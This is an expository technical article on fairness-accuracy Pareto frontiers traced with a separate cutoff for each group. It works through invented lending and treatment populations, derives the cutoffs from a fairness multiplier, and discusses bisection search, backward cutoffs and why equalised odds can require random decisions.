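# Fairness-accuracy frontiers traced with a separate decision rule for each group

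## Cutoffs, groups and the trade-off being measured

In machine learning, a fairness-accuracy frontier is the curve of best available compromises between making automated decisions correct as often as possible and making their results similar across groups of people. These decisions may concern loans, job interviews or bail. One way to trace the curve is to give each group its own decision rule, limit the gap in results between groups, and tighten that limit step by step while keeping as much accuracy as it allows.

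The lender has a file of features on each applicant (income, credit history, debts) and wants to predict whether the applicant will repay. A statistical model turns the features into a **score**, an estimate of the probability of repayment. A score of 0.7 means about seven in ten applicants with those features repay. The lender then picks a **cutoff**, or threshold, and approves everyone above it. At a cutoff of 0.5, an applicant with a score of 0.7 gets the loan and one with a score of 0.4 does not.

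**Accuracy** is the share of decisions that turn out right, meaning loans to people who repay and refusals to people who would have defaulted. If accuracy is all that matters and the scores are the true probabilities of repayment, the best cutoff is 1/2, a standard result that Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan give in *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness. Most real lenders would set a higher cutoff. If a default loses six times what a repaid loan earns, the ratio the chapter uses for illustration, approval is profitable only above a score of 6/7, about 0.86. Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, draw the frontier for any such payoffs, with accuracy as a special case. Accuracy is easier to follow, and most of the literature uses it.

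Now suppose 200 people apply, 100 from each of two **sensitive groups** (groups of people who share a protected attribute such as race, sex or age).

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who would repay | 60 | 40 |
| Loans to them | 54 | 28 |
| Applicants who would not repay | 40 | 60 |
| Loans to them | 8 | 6 |

The lender makes 168 right decisions out of 200, an accuracy of 84%. The **true positive rate** is the share of repayers who get a loan, which is 90% in group A (54 of 60) and 70% in group B (28 of 40). The **false positive rate** is the share of non-repayers who get one, which is 20% in group A and 10% in group B. "Positive" here means the good outcome, repayment. People who build models to predict default or reoffending often use the word for the bad outcome, which swaps the meanings of "false positive" and "false negative".

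A higher cutoff lowers both the false positive rate and the true positive rate, and a lower cutoff raises both. The **ROC curve** (receiver operating characteristic curve) plots all the pairs of rates that a score can reach, with false positives on the horizontal axis and true positives on the vertical. Group A has a false positive rate of 20% and a true positive rate of 90%; a higher cutoff might reduce these to 5% and 75%. Group B has its own curve, and the same cutoff will usually give the two groups different rates.

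**Demographic parity** requires equal approval rates across groups. Here they are 62% and 34%, a gap of 28 points. **Equal opportunity** requires equal true positive rates, which here differ by 20 points. **Equalised odds** requires equal false positive rates as well, and these differ by 10 points. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) proposed the last two definitions as replacements for demographic parity. Part of its argument was that a lender with perfect foresight, who here would approve 60 people in group A and 40 in group B, would meet equalised odds exactly but miss demographic parity by 20 points. How much this counts against demographic parity depends on how far one trusts the repayment record as a measure of merit.

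Hardly any lender will meet one of these conditions exactly, so work on trade-offs needs a number for how badly a rule misses. That number is the **disparity**. For a single rate it is just the absolute difference between the groups. For equalised odds there are two differences to combine, and Tang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *A Theoretical Approach to Characterize the Accuracy-Fairness Trade-off Pareto Frontier*, take their average:

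$$\text{disparity} = \tfrac12\,|\mathrm{TPR}_1-\mathrm{TPR}_0| + \tfrac12\,|\mathrm{FPR}_1-\mathrm{FPR}_0|$$

They write the second term with true negative rates, but the gap is the same because a true negative rate is one minus the false positive rate. The lender above has a disparity of 15 points, which is half of 20 plus half of 10. A rule with a 30-point gap in true positive rates and no gap in false positive rates also has a disparity of 15 points, so the average doesn't show how large each gap is.

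Each rule now has two numbers, its accuracy and its disparity. One rule **dominates** another if it is at least as good on both and strictly better on one. A rule with 84% accuracy and a disparity of 12 points dominates the lender's present rule. Neither the present rule nor one with 81% accuracy and a disparity of 5 points dominates the other, so choosing between them means deciding how much accuracy a ten-point reduction in disparity is worth. The **Pareto frontier** is the set of rules that no other rule dominates. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban, 2024) describes the same curve as a function that gives the lowest error rate any rule can reach at each permitted level of disparity. If the lender can reach at most 86% accuracy with no limit on disparity, 85% with a limit of 10 points and 80%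 with a limit of zero, those are three points on the frontier.

A frontier depends on which decision rules are permitted. Wilms and Heitz allow any rule that a lender could compute from the features, including group membership. A lender who may not use group membership must choose from the smaller set of **group-blind** rules. The frontier over that smaller set can match the one over the full set but never beat it, so two published curves for the same data can differ and both be correct.

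### What "a separate rule for each group" can mean

Separate rules are worth considering because a single cutoff on the score typically cannot satisfy demographic parity or equalised odds, as Benger and Ligett (2026) note in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*. The exception is a score that already satisfies the condition before anyone applies a cutoff. But "separate rules" can refer to quite different practices, and writers don't always make clear which one they mean.

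The simplest version keeps one model and changes only the cutoff for each group. The lender might approve group A above 0.5 and group B above 0.4, which also approves members of group B who score between 0.4 and 0.5. Nobody's score changes, so the order of applicants within each group stays the same. This is a form of **post-processing**, which alters the decisions made from a finished model's scores. It is often the only option. *Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes colleges that buy software to predict which students will drop out. The vendor's contract generally bars the college from changing the model, but the college receives the scores and can act on them.

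Another version **trains a separate model on each group**. Income might count heavily in group A's model and lightly in group B's, while the cutoff could be 0.5 in both. Separate models can correct errors that separate cutoffs cannot. Dwork, Immorlica and colleagues (2017), in *Decoupled classifiers for fair and efficient machine learning*, give an extreme case in which one feature predicts the outcome perfectly in both groups but in opposite directions. In lending, a high value would mean repayment in the majority and default in the minority. The most accurate linear rule that ignores group membership classifies the whole majority correctly and the whole minority incorrectly. Moving the minority's cutoff won't fix this, because the scores rank that group in reverse order. Two separate models classify everyone correctly. The example is artificial, but milder ones are easy to imagine, such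 as a credit record that is less informative for recent immigrants than for people who have borrowed locally for decades.

The lender can also **do both**, as Dwork and colleagues propose. For each group, they train a collection of classifiers that approve different numbers of people, then pick one from each collection. A result for this combined method isn't evidence about cutoffs alone, or vice versa. A single model can also behave like two separate ones if it has group membership among its inputs and is flexible enough to learn a different pattern for each group.

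The alternative to all of these is **joint optimisation**, which means choosing one rule for the pooled population and applying it to everyone. *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* (2025) includes both approaches among its baselines. Its "pooled classifier" is trained on the complete data, while its "trivial partition" splits the data by the sensitive attribute and trains a classifier on each part. When accuracy is the goal, each person counts once, so the larger group has more influence on the rule. Suppose group A makes up three quarters of applicants, and a change of cutoff corrects 2% of decisions in group A but makes 5% of those in group B wrong. Overall accuracy rises by a quarter of a percentage point, so a lender who looks only at the pooled figure will make the change.

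Dwork and colleagues use the term "joint loss" for a loss that depends on the decisions in all groups together, including any gap between them. They minimise it over combinations of separate classifiers, so "joint" does not mean that one pooled rule applies to every group. A lender who wants to limit disparity has to choose the separate cutoffs together, because disparity compares the two groups.

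Educational testers were already debating similar fairness criteria in the 1960s and 1970s. Calders and Verwer (2010) brought per-group models into machine learning with *Three naive Bayes approaches for discrimination-free classification*. They trained one simple probabilistic model for each value of the sensitive attribute, then balanced the models against each other. Hardt and colleagues later introduced per-group cutoffs on a single score and tried them on American credit scores.

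### The population for the worked examples

On real data, it is hard to tell whether a bend in the frontier comes from the trade-off or from a badly trained model. An invented population avoids this problem because every rate can be calculated exactly. The worked examples use a population from Tang and colleagues, who drew one frontier with a separate rule for each group and another with a single rule for everyone. Their version has abstract labels, but here the people are loan applicants, each with a single feature $x$ that can be thought of as a crude index of financial health.

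| | Share of all applicants | Centre of $x$ |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1, repayers | 1/2 | 10 |
| Group 1, non-repayers | 1/4 | 3 |
| Group 0, repayers | 1/8 | 6 |
| Group 0, non-repayers | 1/8 | −1 |

In each row, $x$ follows a normal distribution. Group 1 makes up three quarters of the pool, and two thirds of its members repay. Group 0 makes up the remaining quarter, and half of its members repay.

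Tang and colleagues write the distributions in the form N(10, 2) without making clear whether the 2 is a standard deviation or a variance. The calculations treat it as a standard deviation. With a cutoff halfway between the two centres of group 0, the lender gets about 4% of that group wrong if 2 is the standard deviation, but only about 0.7% if it is the variance. They also define accuracy in two ways. Their main formula gives each kind of correct decision a weight of one half, which, taken literally, would cap accuracy at 50%. Their appendix drops the weights, and the sensible reading is plain accuracy, the share of decisions that are right.

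Suppose everybody faces the same cutoff, $x = 5$ (a round number, not the best choice). In group 1, 99.4% of repayers and 15.9% of non-repayers get loans, compared with 69.1% and 0.1% in group 0. Accuracy over the whole pool is about 92%, and the disparity is about 0.23, or 23 percentage points.

That is a large disparity for a feature that works equally well in both groups. Repayers and non-repayers are seven units apart in each group, with the same spread, so the two ROC curves coincide. Group 0 is four units lower on the scale. The ROC curves of real groups usually differ, and then there may be no pair of cutoffs that gives both groups the same two error rates, except by approving everyone or no one.

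The four-unit shift also means that the same $x$ implies very different things about two people. By Bayes' rule, the odds of repayment at a given $x$ are

$$\text{group 1: } 2\,e^{1.75(x-6.5)} \qquad\qquad \text{group 0: } e^{1.75(x-2.5)}$$

At $x = 5$, an applicant from group 1 has about a 13% chance of repaying, and an applicant from group 0 has about a 99% chance. A lender who sees $x$ but not the group can only average over the two groups, which gives about 46%.

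"One cutoff for everybody" is therefore ambiguous unless we say what the cutoff applies to. If the lender includes group membership when calculating the score and approves everyone above 0.5, the cutoff on $x$ is about 6.1 for group 1 and 2.5 for group 0. In the worked examples, a **shared cutoff** is one value of $x$ for all applicants, which the lender can apply without knowing anyone's group, and **group-specific cutoffs** are two values of $x$. Within each group the odds rise steadily with $x$, so any cutoff on a group's score corresponds to exactly one cutoff on $x$. With only one feature, separate models are therefore equivalent to separate cutoffs.

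## How a fairness limit leads to one cutoff per group, and how varying it traces the frontier

With a separate cutoff for each group, the lender in the worked population can choose from infinitely many pairs of cutoffs, most of which are off the frontier. The lender can find the pairs on the frontier by varying the **fairness multiplier** λ, the weight given to disparity relative to accuracy. At λ = 0 only accuracy counts, and the lender approves everyone with a score above 0.5 in both groups. As λ rises, the two cutoffs move apart until the disparity between the groups disappears. A short formula gives how far each cutoff moves.

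### Counting error and disparity person by person

Approving an applicant with a score of $s$ is a mistake with probability $1-s$, and refusing is a mistake with probability $s$. Switching from refusal to approval therefore changes the expected number of mistakes by $(1-s)-s = 1-2s$. The switch lowers that number by 0.4 at a score of 0.7 and raises it by 0.4 at a score of 0.3.

A lender who refuses everyone has an error rate equal to $r$, the share of applicants who would have repaid. From there, each approval adds its own $1-2s$. For $n$ applicants,

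$$\text{error} = r + \frac1n\sum_i d_i\,(1-2s_i)$$

where $d_i$ is 1 if applicant $i$ gets the loan and 0 if not.

Disparity breaks up in the same way. Let $p_1$ and $p_0$ be the two groups' shares of all applicants. Group 1 has $np_1$ members, so each approval there raises its approval rate by $1/(np_1)$. Each approval in group 0 raises that group's rate by $1/(np_0)$, which narrows the gap if group 1 is ahead. For demographic parity, then,

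$$\text{gap} = \frac1n\sum_i d_i\,w_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{1}{p_1}\ \text{in group 1}, \qquad w_i = -\frac{1}{p_0}\ \text{in group 0.}$$

Equal opportunity concerns only the people who would repay. The lender doesn't know who they are, but an applicant with a score of 0.7 counts, on average, as 0.7 of a repayer. The weights become $s/p_{11}$ in group 1 and $-s/p_{01}$ in group 0, where $p_{a1}$ is the share of all applicants who are in group $a$ and would repay. For the gap in false positive rates, $1-s$ replaces $s$ and the shares of non-repayers replace the shares of repayers. Zeng and colleagues call such measures linear, meaning that approving a given applicant changes the gap by the same amount whatever the lender decides about everyone else.

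The gap is group 1's rate minus group 0's. Group 1 has the higher rate in the example population, so λ will be positive. If group 0 had the higher rate, λ would be negative and all the directions described below would reverse.

Now multiply the gap by λ and add it to the error:

$$\text{error} + \lambda\cdot\text{gap} = r + \frac1n\sum_i d_i\,\bigl(1-2s_i+\lambda w_i\bigr)$$

Each term in the sum belongs to one person. To make the total as small as possible, the lender can go through the applicants one at a time and approve those whose bracket is negative, which means those with

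$$2s_i - 1 > \lambda w_i.$$

The left side is the expected gain in accuracy from approving the applicant, and the right side is the penalty for the effect on the gap. For a fixed λ, the problem therefore splits into one problem per group. Two loan officers given the same λ could each handle one group without consulting each other. Only the choice of λ needs information from both groups, because λ determines the size of the gap.

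The rule found this way is the most accurate one for its level of disparity. Suppose the rule for some positive λ has a gap of 10 points, and another rule has a gap of 10 points or less and fewer errors. The second rule would then have a smaller total of error plus λ times gap, which is impossible because the first rule minimizes that total. Zeng and colleagues get the same result from the Neyman-Pearson lemma of 1933, which identifies the statistical test that detects as many real effects as possible for a permitted rate of false alarms. The fairness problem has the same form, with accuracy in place of detection and disparity in place of false alarms.

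### Where the cutoffs fall

Putting the weights into the inequality and solving for $s$ gives the cutoffs. Write $a=1$ or $a=0$ for the group, so that $2a-1$ is $+1$ for group 1 and $-1$ for group 0. The lender approves when

$$\text{demographic parity:}\quad s > \frac12 + \frac{(2a-1)\lambda}{2p_a}$$

$$\text{equal opportunity:}\quad s > \frac{p_{a1}}{2p_{a1}-(2a-1)\lambda}$$

The demographic parity formula in Corollary 4.3 of Zeng and colleagues' paper (February 2024 version) has $p_a$ in the denominator where it should have $2p_a$. Their Theorem 4.2 implies the factor of 2, and Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026) include it in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*. The error doesn't matter if the same version of the formula is used throughout, since it only rescales λ. But the corollary as printed mixes the two versions, and finding λ with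 one and setting the cutoffs with the other moves both cutoffs twice as far as they should go.

In the worked population, group 1 makes up three quarters of applicants. At λ = 0.1, the demographic parity cutoffs are 0.5 + 0.1/1.5 ≈ 0.57 for group 1 and 0.5 − 0.1/0.5 = 0.30 for group 0. The smaller group's cutoff moves three times as far from 0.5 because each decision in a small group has more effect on that group's approval rate. Among 1,000 applicants, refusing one more of the 750 in group 1 narrows the gap by 0.13 percentage points, while approving one more of the 250 in group 0 narrows it by 0.4. For a given λ, it is therefore worth giving up three times as much accuracy for the second decision as for the first.

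The number of people affected is similar in the two groups. For every 1,000 applicants overall, going from λ = 0 to λ = 0.1 adds about 5 approvals in group 0 and removes about 5 in group 1. The gap in approval rates falls from 17.0 to 14.2 points, and accuracy falls from 96.2% to 96.1%. The number of decisions that change depends on how many applicants score near the cutoff, which the formula does not include.

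Equal opportunity depends on the number of repayers rather than the number of applicants. Per 1,000 applicants there are 500 repayers in group 1 and 125 in group 0. The most accurate rule already comes close to equal opportunity, with true positive rates of 97.4% in group 1 and 96.0% in group 0. The remaining gap closes at λ = 1/12, with cutoffs of 6/11 (about 0.55) for group 1 and 3/8 for group 0. Both groups then have a true positive rate of 97.1%, and accuracy is only about 0.05 percentage points lower than under the most accurate rule. The accuracy lost by equalising the groups can therefore vary greatly with the measure being equalised, even in the same population.

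The derivation carries over to other goals with small changes. A lender whose break-even score is 6/7 shifts the cutoffs from 6/7 rather than 1/2. With more than two groups, Zeng and colleagues show that exact demographic parity needs a separate multiplier $\lambda_a$ for each group. Each group's cutoff is then $1/2+\lambda_a/(2p_a)$, and the multipliers add up to zero.

The same argument works for limits on a ratio. American employment guidelines use a four-fifths rule of thumb, under which one group's selection rate should be at least 80% of another's. *The cost of fairness in classification* (Menon and Williamson, 2017) shows that a limit of this kind is equivalent to a limit on a weighted sum of error rates, where an "error" is a wrong guess about a person's group based on the decision they received. In the notation here, group 0's rate minus 0.8 times group 1's rate must not be negative.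 Each approval again makes a fixed contribution to this difference, so the argument holds with $0.8/p_1$ in place of $1/p_1$.

Before these formulas, Hardt and colleagues used cutoffs by group to reach exact equal opportunity. According to Zeng and colleagues, Corbett-Davies and co-authors showed in 2017 that the most accurate rules under several exact fairness conditions are cutoffs by group, but did not work out where the cutoffs lie. Both papers required full parity, which is one end point of the frontier. Menon and Williamson extended the result to partial fairness. They subtracted λ times a fairness measure from the error, for both demographic parity and equal opportunity, and found that the best rule has one constant cutoff per group when the lender can use group membership. When it can't, the cutoff varies with how strongly an applicant's features indicate the group. Zeng and colleagues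 then showed how to find the λ that meets a chosen disparity limit, and extended the method to false positive rates.

### Sweeping from one end of the frontier to the other

In practice a lender, or a regulator, is more likely to name a limit such as 10 points than a value of λ. The formulas give the gap for any λ, and what the lender needs is the reverse. Zeng and colleagues prove that the gap never grows as λ increases, and that the error never falls as λ moves away from zero. The lender can therefore search by repeated halving, or **bisection**. For demographic parity with group 1 ahead, it goes like this:

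1. Compute the gap at λ = 0. If it is already within the limit, keep both cutoffs at 0.5 and stop.
2. Otherwise set a lower end of 0 and an upper end equal to the smaller group's share of applicants.
3. Take the λ halfway between the two ends, set both cutoffs from the formula and compute the gap.
4. If the gap is above the limit, make this λ the new lower end. If not, make it the new upper end.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the two ends nearly meet, and use the upper end, which satisfies the limit.

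Repeating the whole search for limits of, say, 15, 10, 5 and 0 points gives four points on the frontier.

Sharma and colleagues prove that the search never needs to go beyond the larger group's share. For two groups, the smaller share is enough. In the worked population that share is 0.25, and at λ = 0.25 the formula puts group 0's cutoff at zero, so everyone in group 0 gets a loan and group 1 can't still be ahead. For equal opportunity, the upper end of the search is the leading group's share of repayers, $p_{11}$ here, because there group 1's cutoff reaches 1 and nobody in that group gets a loan.

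With a limit of 10 points, the search in the worked population begins as follows.

| λ | Cutoff, group 1 | Cutoff, group 0 | Gap in approval rates | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 17.0 points | raise λ |
| 0.125 | 0.58 | 0.25 | 13.4 points | raise λ |
| 0.1875 | 0.63 | 0.13 | 10.5 points | raise λ |
| 0.2188 | 0.65 | 0.06 | 7.6 points | lower λ |
| 0.2031 | 0.64 | 0.09 | 9.3 points | lower λ |

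The solution is near λ = 0.195, with cutoffs of about 0.63 and 0.11 and an accuracy of 95.4%. The 0.11 cutoff adds only about 14 loans per 1,000 applicants, because most scores in this population are close to 0 or 1. But it lets in applicants who will almost certainly default, and it triples the share of group 0's non-repayers who get a loan, from 4% to 12%. Under demographic parity, these loans count as a benefit even if the defaults hurt the borrowers too.

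Zeng and colleagues' pseudocode for this search has two errors. It calculates the midpoint as half the difference between the two ends instead of half their sum, and it lowers the upper end when the gap is too large, which moves the search back towards zero.

Their simulations suggest that the method works well when the model is good. They drew 10,000 training cases and 5,000 test cases from an invented population whose true frontier they could calculate. With a demographic parity limit of 10 points, their cutoff method produced an average gap of 10.0 points in the test data (standard deviation 1.7 points between runs) and an accuracy of 73.6%, the same as the true frontier. With a limit of zero, the average gap was 1.3 points and the accuracy was 72.2%, against a true best of 72.7%. The simulation favoured the method because the type of model they trained was the right one for that population.

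A lender who wants the whole curve can skip the search and compute the cutoffs for a fixed list of λ values. Sharma and colleagues point out that when the scores and gaps are estimates, fixing the list in advance means standard bounds on the chance of error apply to all the points together. Bisection needs fewer evaluations to reach a particular limit, but it uses the estimated gap to choose the next λ, so the same bounds don't directly apply.

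A cruder method doesn't use λ. Wilms and Heitz try every combination of cutoffs on a fine grid, calculate the lender's payoff and the disparity for each, and discard every combination that another one dominates. With two groups and 100 possible cutoffs each, there are 10,000 pairs to check. Sorting the pairs from smallest disparity to largest and keeping only those with a higher payoff than every earlier pair leaves the undominated ones. This works for fairness measures that have no convenient formula, but the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of groups. Five groups with 100 cutoffs each give ten billion combinations.

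Neither method needs the applicants' features once the scores exist. Wilms and Heitz observe that the frontier's position depends only on the groups' sizes and how the true probabilities are distributed within each group. An auditor with good estimates of those distributions could draw the frontier and see how far a lender's current rule is from it, without building a model to predict individual repayment.

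If a scorecard has only ten levels and 200 applicants share the score 0.4, a cutoff must approve all 200 or none, and the gap may jump past the limit. Zeng and colleagues handle this by approving applicants at exactly the cutoff with some probability. This randomization is unnecessary when scores vary smoothly and the limit applies to a single rate.

### A more general theorem, and cutoffs that work backwards

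Wilms and Heitz drop the assumption, made so far, that an approval is always good for the person who gets it. They give every outcome one value for the decision-maker and another for the person concerned, so that a loan can benefit someone who repays and harm someone who defaults. Disparity can then be any single number calculated from the groups' average benefits, such as the difference between them or, following the philosopher John Rawls, the average benefit of the worse-off group. The averages can cover everyone in a group, or only those with a given outcome or a given decision.

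They prove that every rule on the frontier still uses one cutoff per group. The proof exchanges decisions within a group. Suppose a lender measures disparity by approval rates and refuses an applicant with a score of 0.7 while approving another in the same group with 0.6. Swapping the two decisions adds 0.1 to the expected number of repaid loans. It doesn't change the group's approval rate, so the disparity stays the same, and the original rule was therefore not on the frontier. Such swaps remain possible until everyone approved in the group has a higher score than everyone refused, which means the group has a single cutoff.

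When benefits vary with the score, the swap can't always be one for one. Approving someone at 0.7 may raise the group's average benefit by more than refusing someone at 0.6 lowers it, so the proof changes the two approval probabilities in the proportion that keeps the average constant. It then shows, case by case, that some such change raises the decision-maker's payoff unless the group already has a cutoff. Surprisingly, the cutoff rule may approve people below the cutoff instead of above it.

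Wilms and Heitz demonstrate this with two invented groups of equal size. The average probability of a positive outcome is 0.45 in group 0 and 0.625 in group 1. The decision-maker gains 1 from a correct approval and loses 0.5 from a wrong one, so approval benefits the decision-maker on average only when the score is above 1/3. The person gains 1 from a correct approval and loses 1 from a wrong one, so approval benefits them on average only when the score is above 1/2. Wilms and Heitz suggest medical treatment as a realistic case, where a drug saves people who have a disease but causes severe side effects in people who don't.

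Disparity in this example is the difference in average benefit, and group 1 is ahead. Part of the frontier consists of raising group 0's cutoff from 1/3 towards 1/2, which spares some of its members a treatment that would probably harm them. The other way to narrow the gap is to make group 1 worse off, and the costs of doing that explain the backward cutoff. They follow directly from the payoffs:

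| Change in group 1 | Loss to the decision-maker | Fall in the person's expected benefit | Loss per unit of benefit removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat someone at 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.33 |
| Treat someone at 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| Refuse someone at 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Refuse someone at 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.17 |
| Refuse someone at 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 2.00 |

To remove benefit from group 1 with the least loss of payoff, the clinic first treats people who almost certainly don't have the disease, then refuses those who most certainly do. Wilms and Heitz find this order when they test four million combinations of cutoffs. While the gap is above about 0.18, both groups have ordinary cutoffs. At about 0.18, the clinic following the frontier rule treats everyone in group 1 and uses a cutoff of 0.42 for group 0. Below 0.18, group 1's cutoff reverses, so the clinic treats its members with low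 scores and turns away those with high ones. At a gap of zero, this rule gives the clinic a clearly higher payoff than any pair of ordinary cutoffs.

No sensible clinic would do this. The example is best read as a warning about using the absolute difference in benefit as the measure, because harming the better-off group then counts as progress. If the clinic used the Rawlsian measure on the same population, the backward cutoff would disappear, because harming group 1 doesn't benefit group 0. The clinic would then trace the frontier by raising group 0's cutoff from 1/3 to 1/2 and leaving group 1's cutoff unchanged.

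For measures based on the average benefit of a whole group, a backward cutoff can occur only if approval helps people at some scores and harms them at others. Under demographic parity, equal opportunity and equal false positive rates, every approval moves the group's rate in the same direction, so ordinary cutoffs are always best. Backward cutoffs can be best under measures that cover only the people approved. If a lender must equalise the share of approved applicants who repay, it may be able to lower the leading group's share with the least loss by refusing that group's best applicants. Wilms and Heitz credit this case to a 2022 paper by Baumann, Hannák and Heitz.

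### Why equalised odds can require random decisions

Equalised odds limits the gaps between groups in both true positive rate and false positive rate, and Wilms and Heitz state that their theorem does not cover it. A cutoff places each group at a point on its own ROC curve, so two groups can have the same pair of rates only at a point where their curves meet.

In the worked population the two groups' curves coincide, so the cutoffs of 6/11 and 3/8 equalise the true positive rates and also give both groups a false positive rate of 5.4%. Curves that differ may still cross, but if one group is easier to predict throughout, they meet only at the two corners, where the lender approves nobody or everybody.

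The lender can still reach points below a curve by making some decisions at random. Ignoring the score and tossing a coin gives a false positive rate and a true positive rate of 50% each. Using the score for some applicants and the coin for the rest can give any point on the line between the score's result and the coin's. Exact equality is therefore possible if the lender makes worse decisions for the more predictable group.

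A new pair of groups shows how much worse. The groups are equal in size, half the members of each repay, and $x$ is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 among repayers and among non-repayers. The means for repayers and non-repayers are two units apart in group 1 and one unit apart in group 0. With a score cutoff of 0.5 in both groups, the true and false positive rates are 84% and 16% in group 1, and 69% and 31% in group 0. To give group 1 the same rates as group 0, the lender can apply the cutoff to a random 56% of group 1 and toss a coin for the other 44%. Or it can approve the highest scores, refuse the lowest and toss a coin for everyone between about 0.07 and 0.93, which is 59% of the group.

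| Largest gap allowed in either rate | Best accuracy with random decisions | Best accuracy with a pair of cutoffs |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 76.6% | 76.6% |
| 1 point | 69.6% | 54.8% |
| Zero | 69.1% | 50.0% |

Theorem 4.7 of Zeng and colleagues conflicts with these figures. Under the theorem, for any limit above zero, some pair of cutoffs is the most accurate rule that keeps both gaps within the limit. Zeng and colleagues limit the larger of the two gaps, whereas Tang and colleagues average them. But in this example, a pair of cutoffs that keeps both gaps within one point must approve almost nobody or almost everybody, and it is 15 percentage points less accurate than random decisions. Cutoffs remain less accurate at every limit below 15 points, the whole range in which the limit has any effect. The theorem as printed in the February 2024 version is therefore too broad. It can still hold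 where the curves coincide or the limit is loose, and the results for a single gap don't depend on it.

The multipliers show what goes wrong. Put the same price μ on group 1's lead in true positive rates and on its lead in avoiding false positives. Each combination of group and outcome makes up a quarter of the applicants, so approving a member of group 1 with score $s$ changes the total by

$$(1-2s) + 4\mu s - 4\mu(1-s) = (1-2s)(1-4\mu).$$

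As long as μ is below 1/4, the sign depends only on whether $s$ is above 0.5, so the cutoff stays at 0.5. Above 1/4 the sign flips, and the best rule would approve group 1's worst applicants and refuse its best. At exactly 1/4, every decision in group 1 adds zero, so any rule for that group, including a random one, gives the same total. All the frontier rules between no limit and exact equality have μ = 1/4. Zeng and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover these rules, because it allows only multipliers strictly inside a range and 1/4 lies at a corner of that range.

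A sweep over cutoffs alone will also miss these rules, however fine the grid. Group 0's cutoff stays at 0.5, so none of its members gets a different decision. All of the accuracy loss is in group 1, where accuracy drops from 84% to 69%.

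## Why accuracy falls slowly at first and steeply later

Under the most accurate rule, an applicant with a score of 0.51 and one with a score of 0.99 both get a loan. Refusing applicants like the first barely lowers accuracy, because 49 in 100 of them would default. Refusing applicants like the second is a mistake 99 times in 100. A lender who wants to narrow the gap between groups with the least loss of accuracy will therefore start with people whose chance of repaying is close to one half, and will reverse decisions that are almost certainly right only when the limit on the gap is tight.

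### The price of a reversed decision

Reversing the decision on someone with score $s$ adds $|2s-1|$ mistakes on average. The total accuracy lost is the sum of these amounts over everyone whose decision changes, divided by the number of applicants:

$$\text{accuracy lost} = \frac1n\sum_{\text{reversed}} |2s_i-1|$$

Menon and Williamson prove a version of this formula for any break-even score, replacing $|2s-1|$ with the distance between the score and the break-even score.

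Under demographic parity, each reversal in group $a$ also narrows the gap by $1/(np_a)$. The accuracy lost per unit of gap closed is therefore $p_a|2s-1|$, where $p_a$ is the group's share of applicants. In the worked population, this loss is 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1 for approving someone from group 0 with a score of 0.30, and 0.75 × 0.13, or about 0.1, for refusing someone from group 1 with a score of 0.57. These two scores are the cutoffs for λ = 0.1. At any λ, the loss per unit of gap for the last decision reversed in each group is exactly λ. If the loss were lower in one group, the lender could close the same gap with fewer mistakes by reversing more decisions in that group and fewer in the other.

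### The slope of the frontier is λ

Take the best rules for two values of the multiplier, λ and a slightly larger λ′. Call their errors $E$ and $E'$ and their gaps $G$ and $G'$. The first rule has the lowest possible total of error plus λ times gap, so $E+\lambda G \le E'+\lambda G'$. The second has the lowest total at λ′, so $E'+\lambda' G' \le E+\lambda' G$. Together, these give

$$\lambda\,(G-G') \;\le\; E'-E \;\le\; \lambda'\,(G-G').$$

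The extra error per unit of gap closed lies between the two multipliers, λ and λ′, so it approaches λ as λ′ approaches λ. Zeng and colleagues reach the same bounds by adding up the decisions that differ between the two rules. At λ = 0.1, closing the gap by one more percentage point lowers accuracy by a tenth of a percentage point.

The most accurate rule has λ = 0, so the frontier starts out flat, provided some applicants have scores close to 0.5. The accuracy lost per additional point of gap closed then rises roughly in proportion to the gap already closed, so the total loss grows roughly with the square of that gap. In the worked population, closing the first point of the demographic parity gap lowers accuracy by about 0.02 percentage points, and closing the first two lowers it by about 0.08.

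A similar relation holds when the axes are the two groups' prediction errors instead of accuracy and disparity. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) finds a strictly convex curve with slope −λ/(1−λ), where λ is the weight on the first group's error and 1−λ is the weight on the second's. Starting from the model that is best for the second group, the first improvements for the first group raise the second group's error very little. Towards the model that is best for the first group, the increase in the second group's error per unit of improvement for the first grows without limit.

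### Demographic parity in the worked population

| λ | Cutoff, group 1 | Cutoff, group 0 | Gap in approval rates | Accuracy | Accuracy lost per point closed since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 17.0 points | 96.2% | |
| 0.10 | 0.57 | 0.30 | 14.2 points | 96.1% | 0.05 |
| 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.10 | 9.6 points | 95.3% | 0.16 |
| 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.02 | 2.4 points | 93.7% | 0.23 |
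| 0.244 | 0.66 | 0.01 | 0 | 93.1% | 0.24 |

The figures in the last column are in percentage points, and each lies between the λ of its own row and the λ of the row above, as the inequality requires. Closing the first quarter of the gap lowers accuracy by 0.3 percentage points, while closing the last quarter lowers it by 1.0.

At exact parity, group 0's cutoff is so low that 99 in 100 of the people just above it will default. For every 1,000 applicants across both groups, the lender makes 38 more loans to group 0 than under the most accurate rule, and 34 of them go to people who don't repay. It makes 12 fewer loans to group 1, 7 of which would have been repaid. Nearly all the extra mistakes are in group 0, where accuracy falls from 96.0% to 84.5%, compared with a fall from 96.3% to 96.0% in group 1. Overall accuracy is 93.1%, which hides the drop in group 0 because that group is small.

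Group 0's size also limits how steep this curve can get. Approving one more of its members adds at most one mistake and closes the gap by $1/(np_0)$, so the accuracy lost per unit of gap closed can't exceed the group's share of applicants, 0.25. The curve is nearly that steep at λ = 0.244.

### Why each further point costs at least as much as the last

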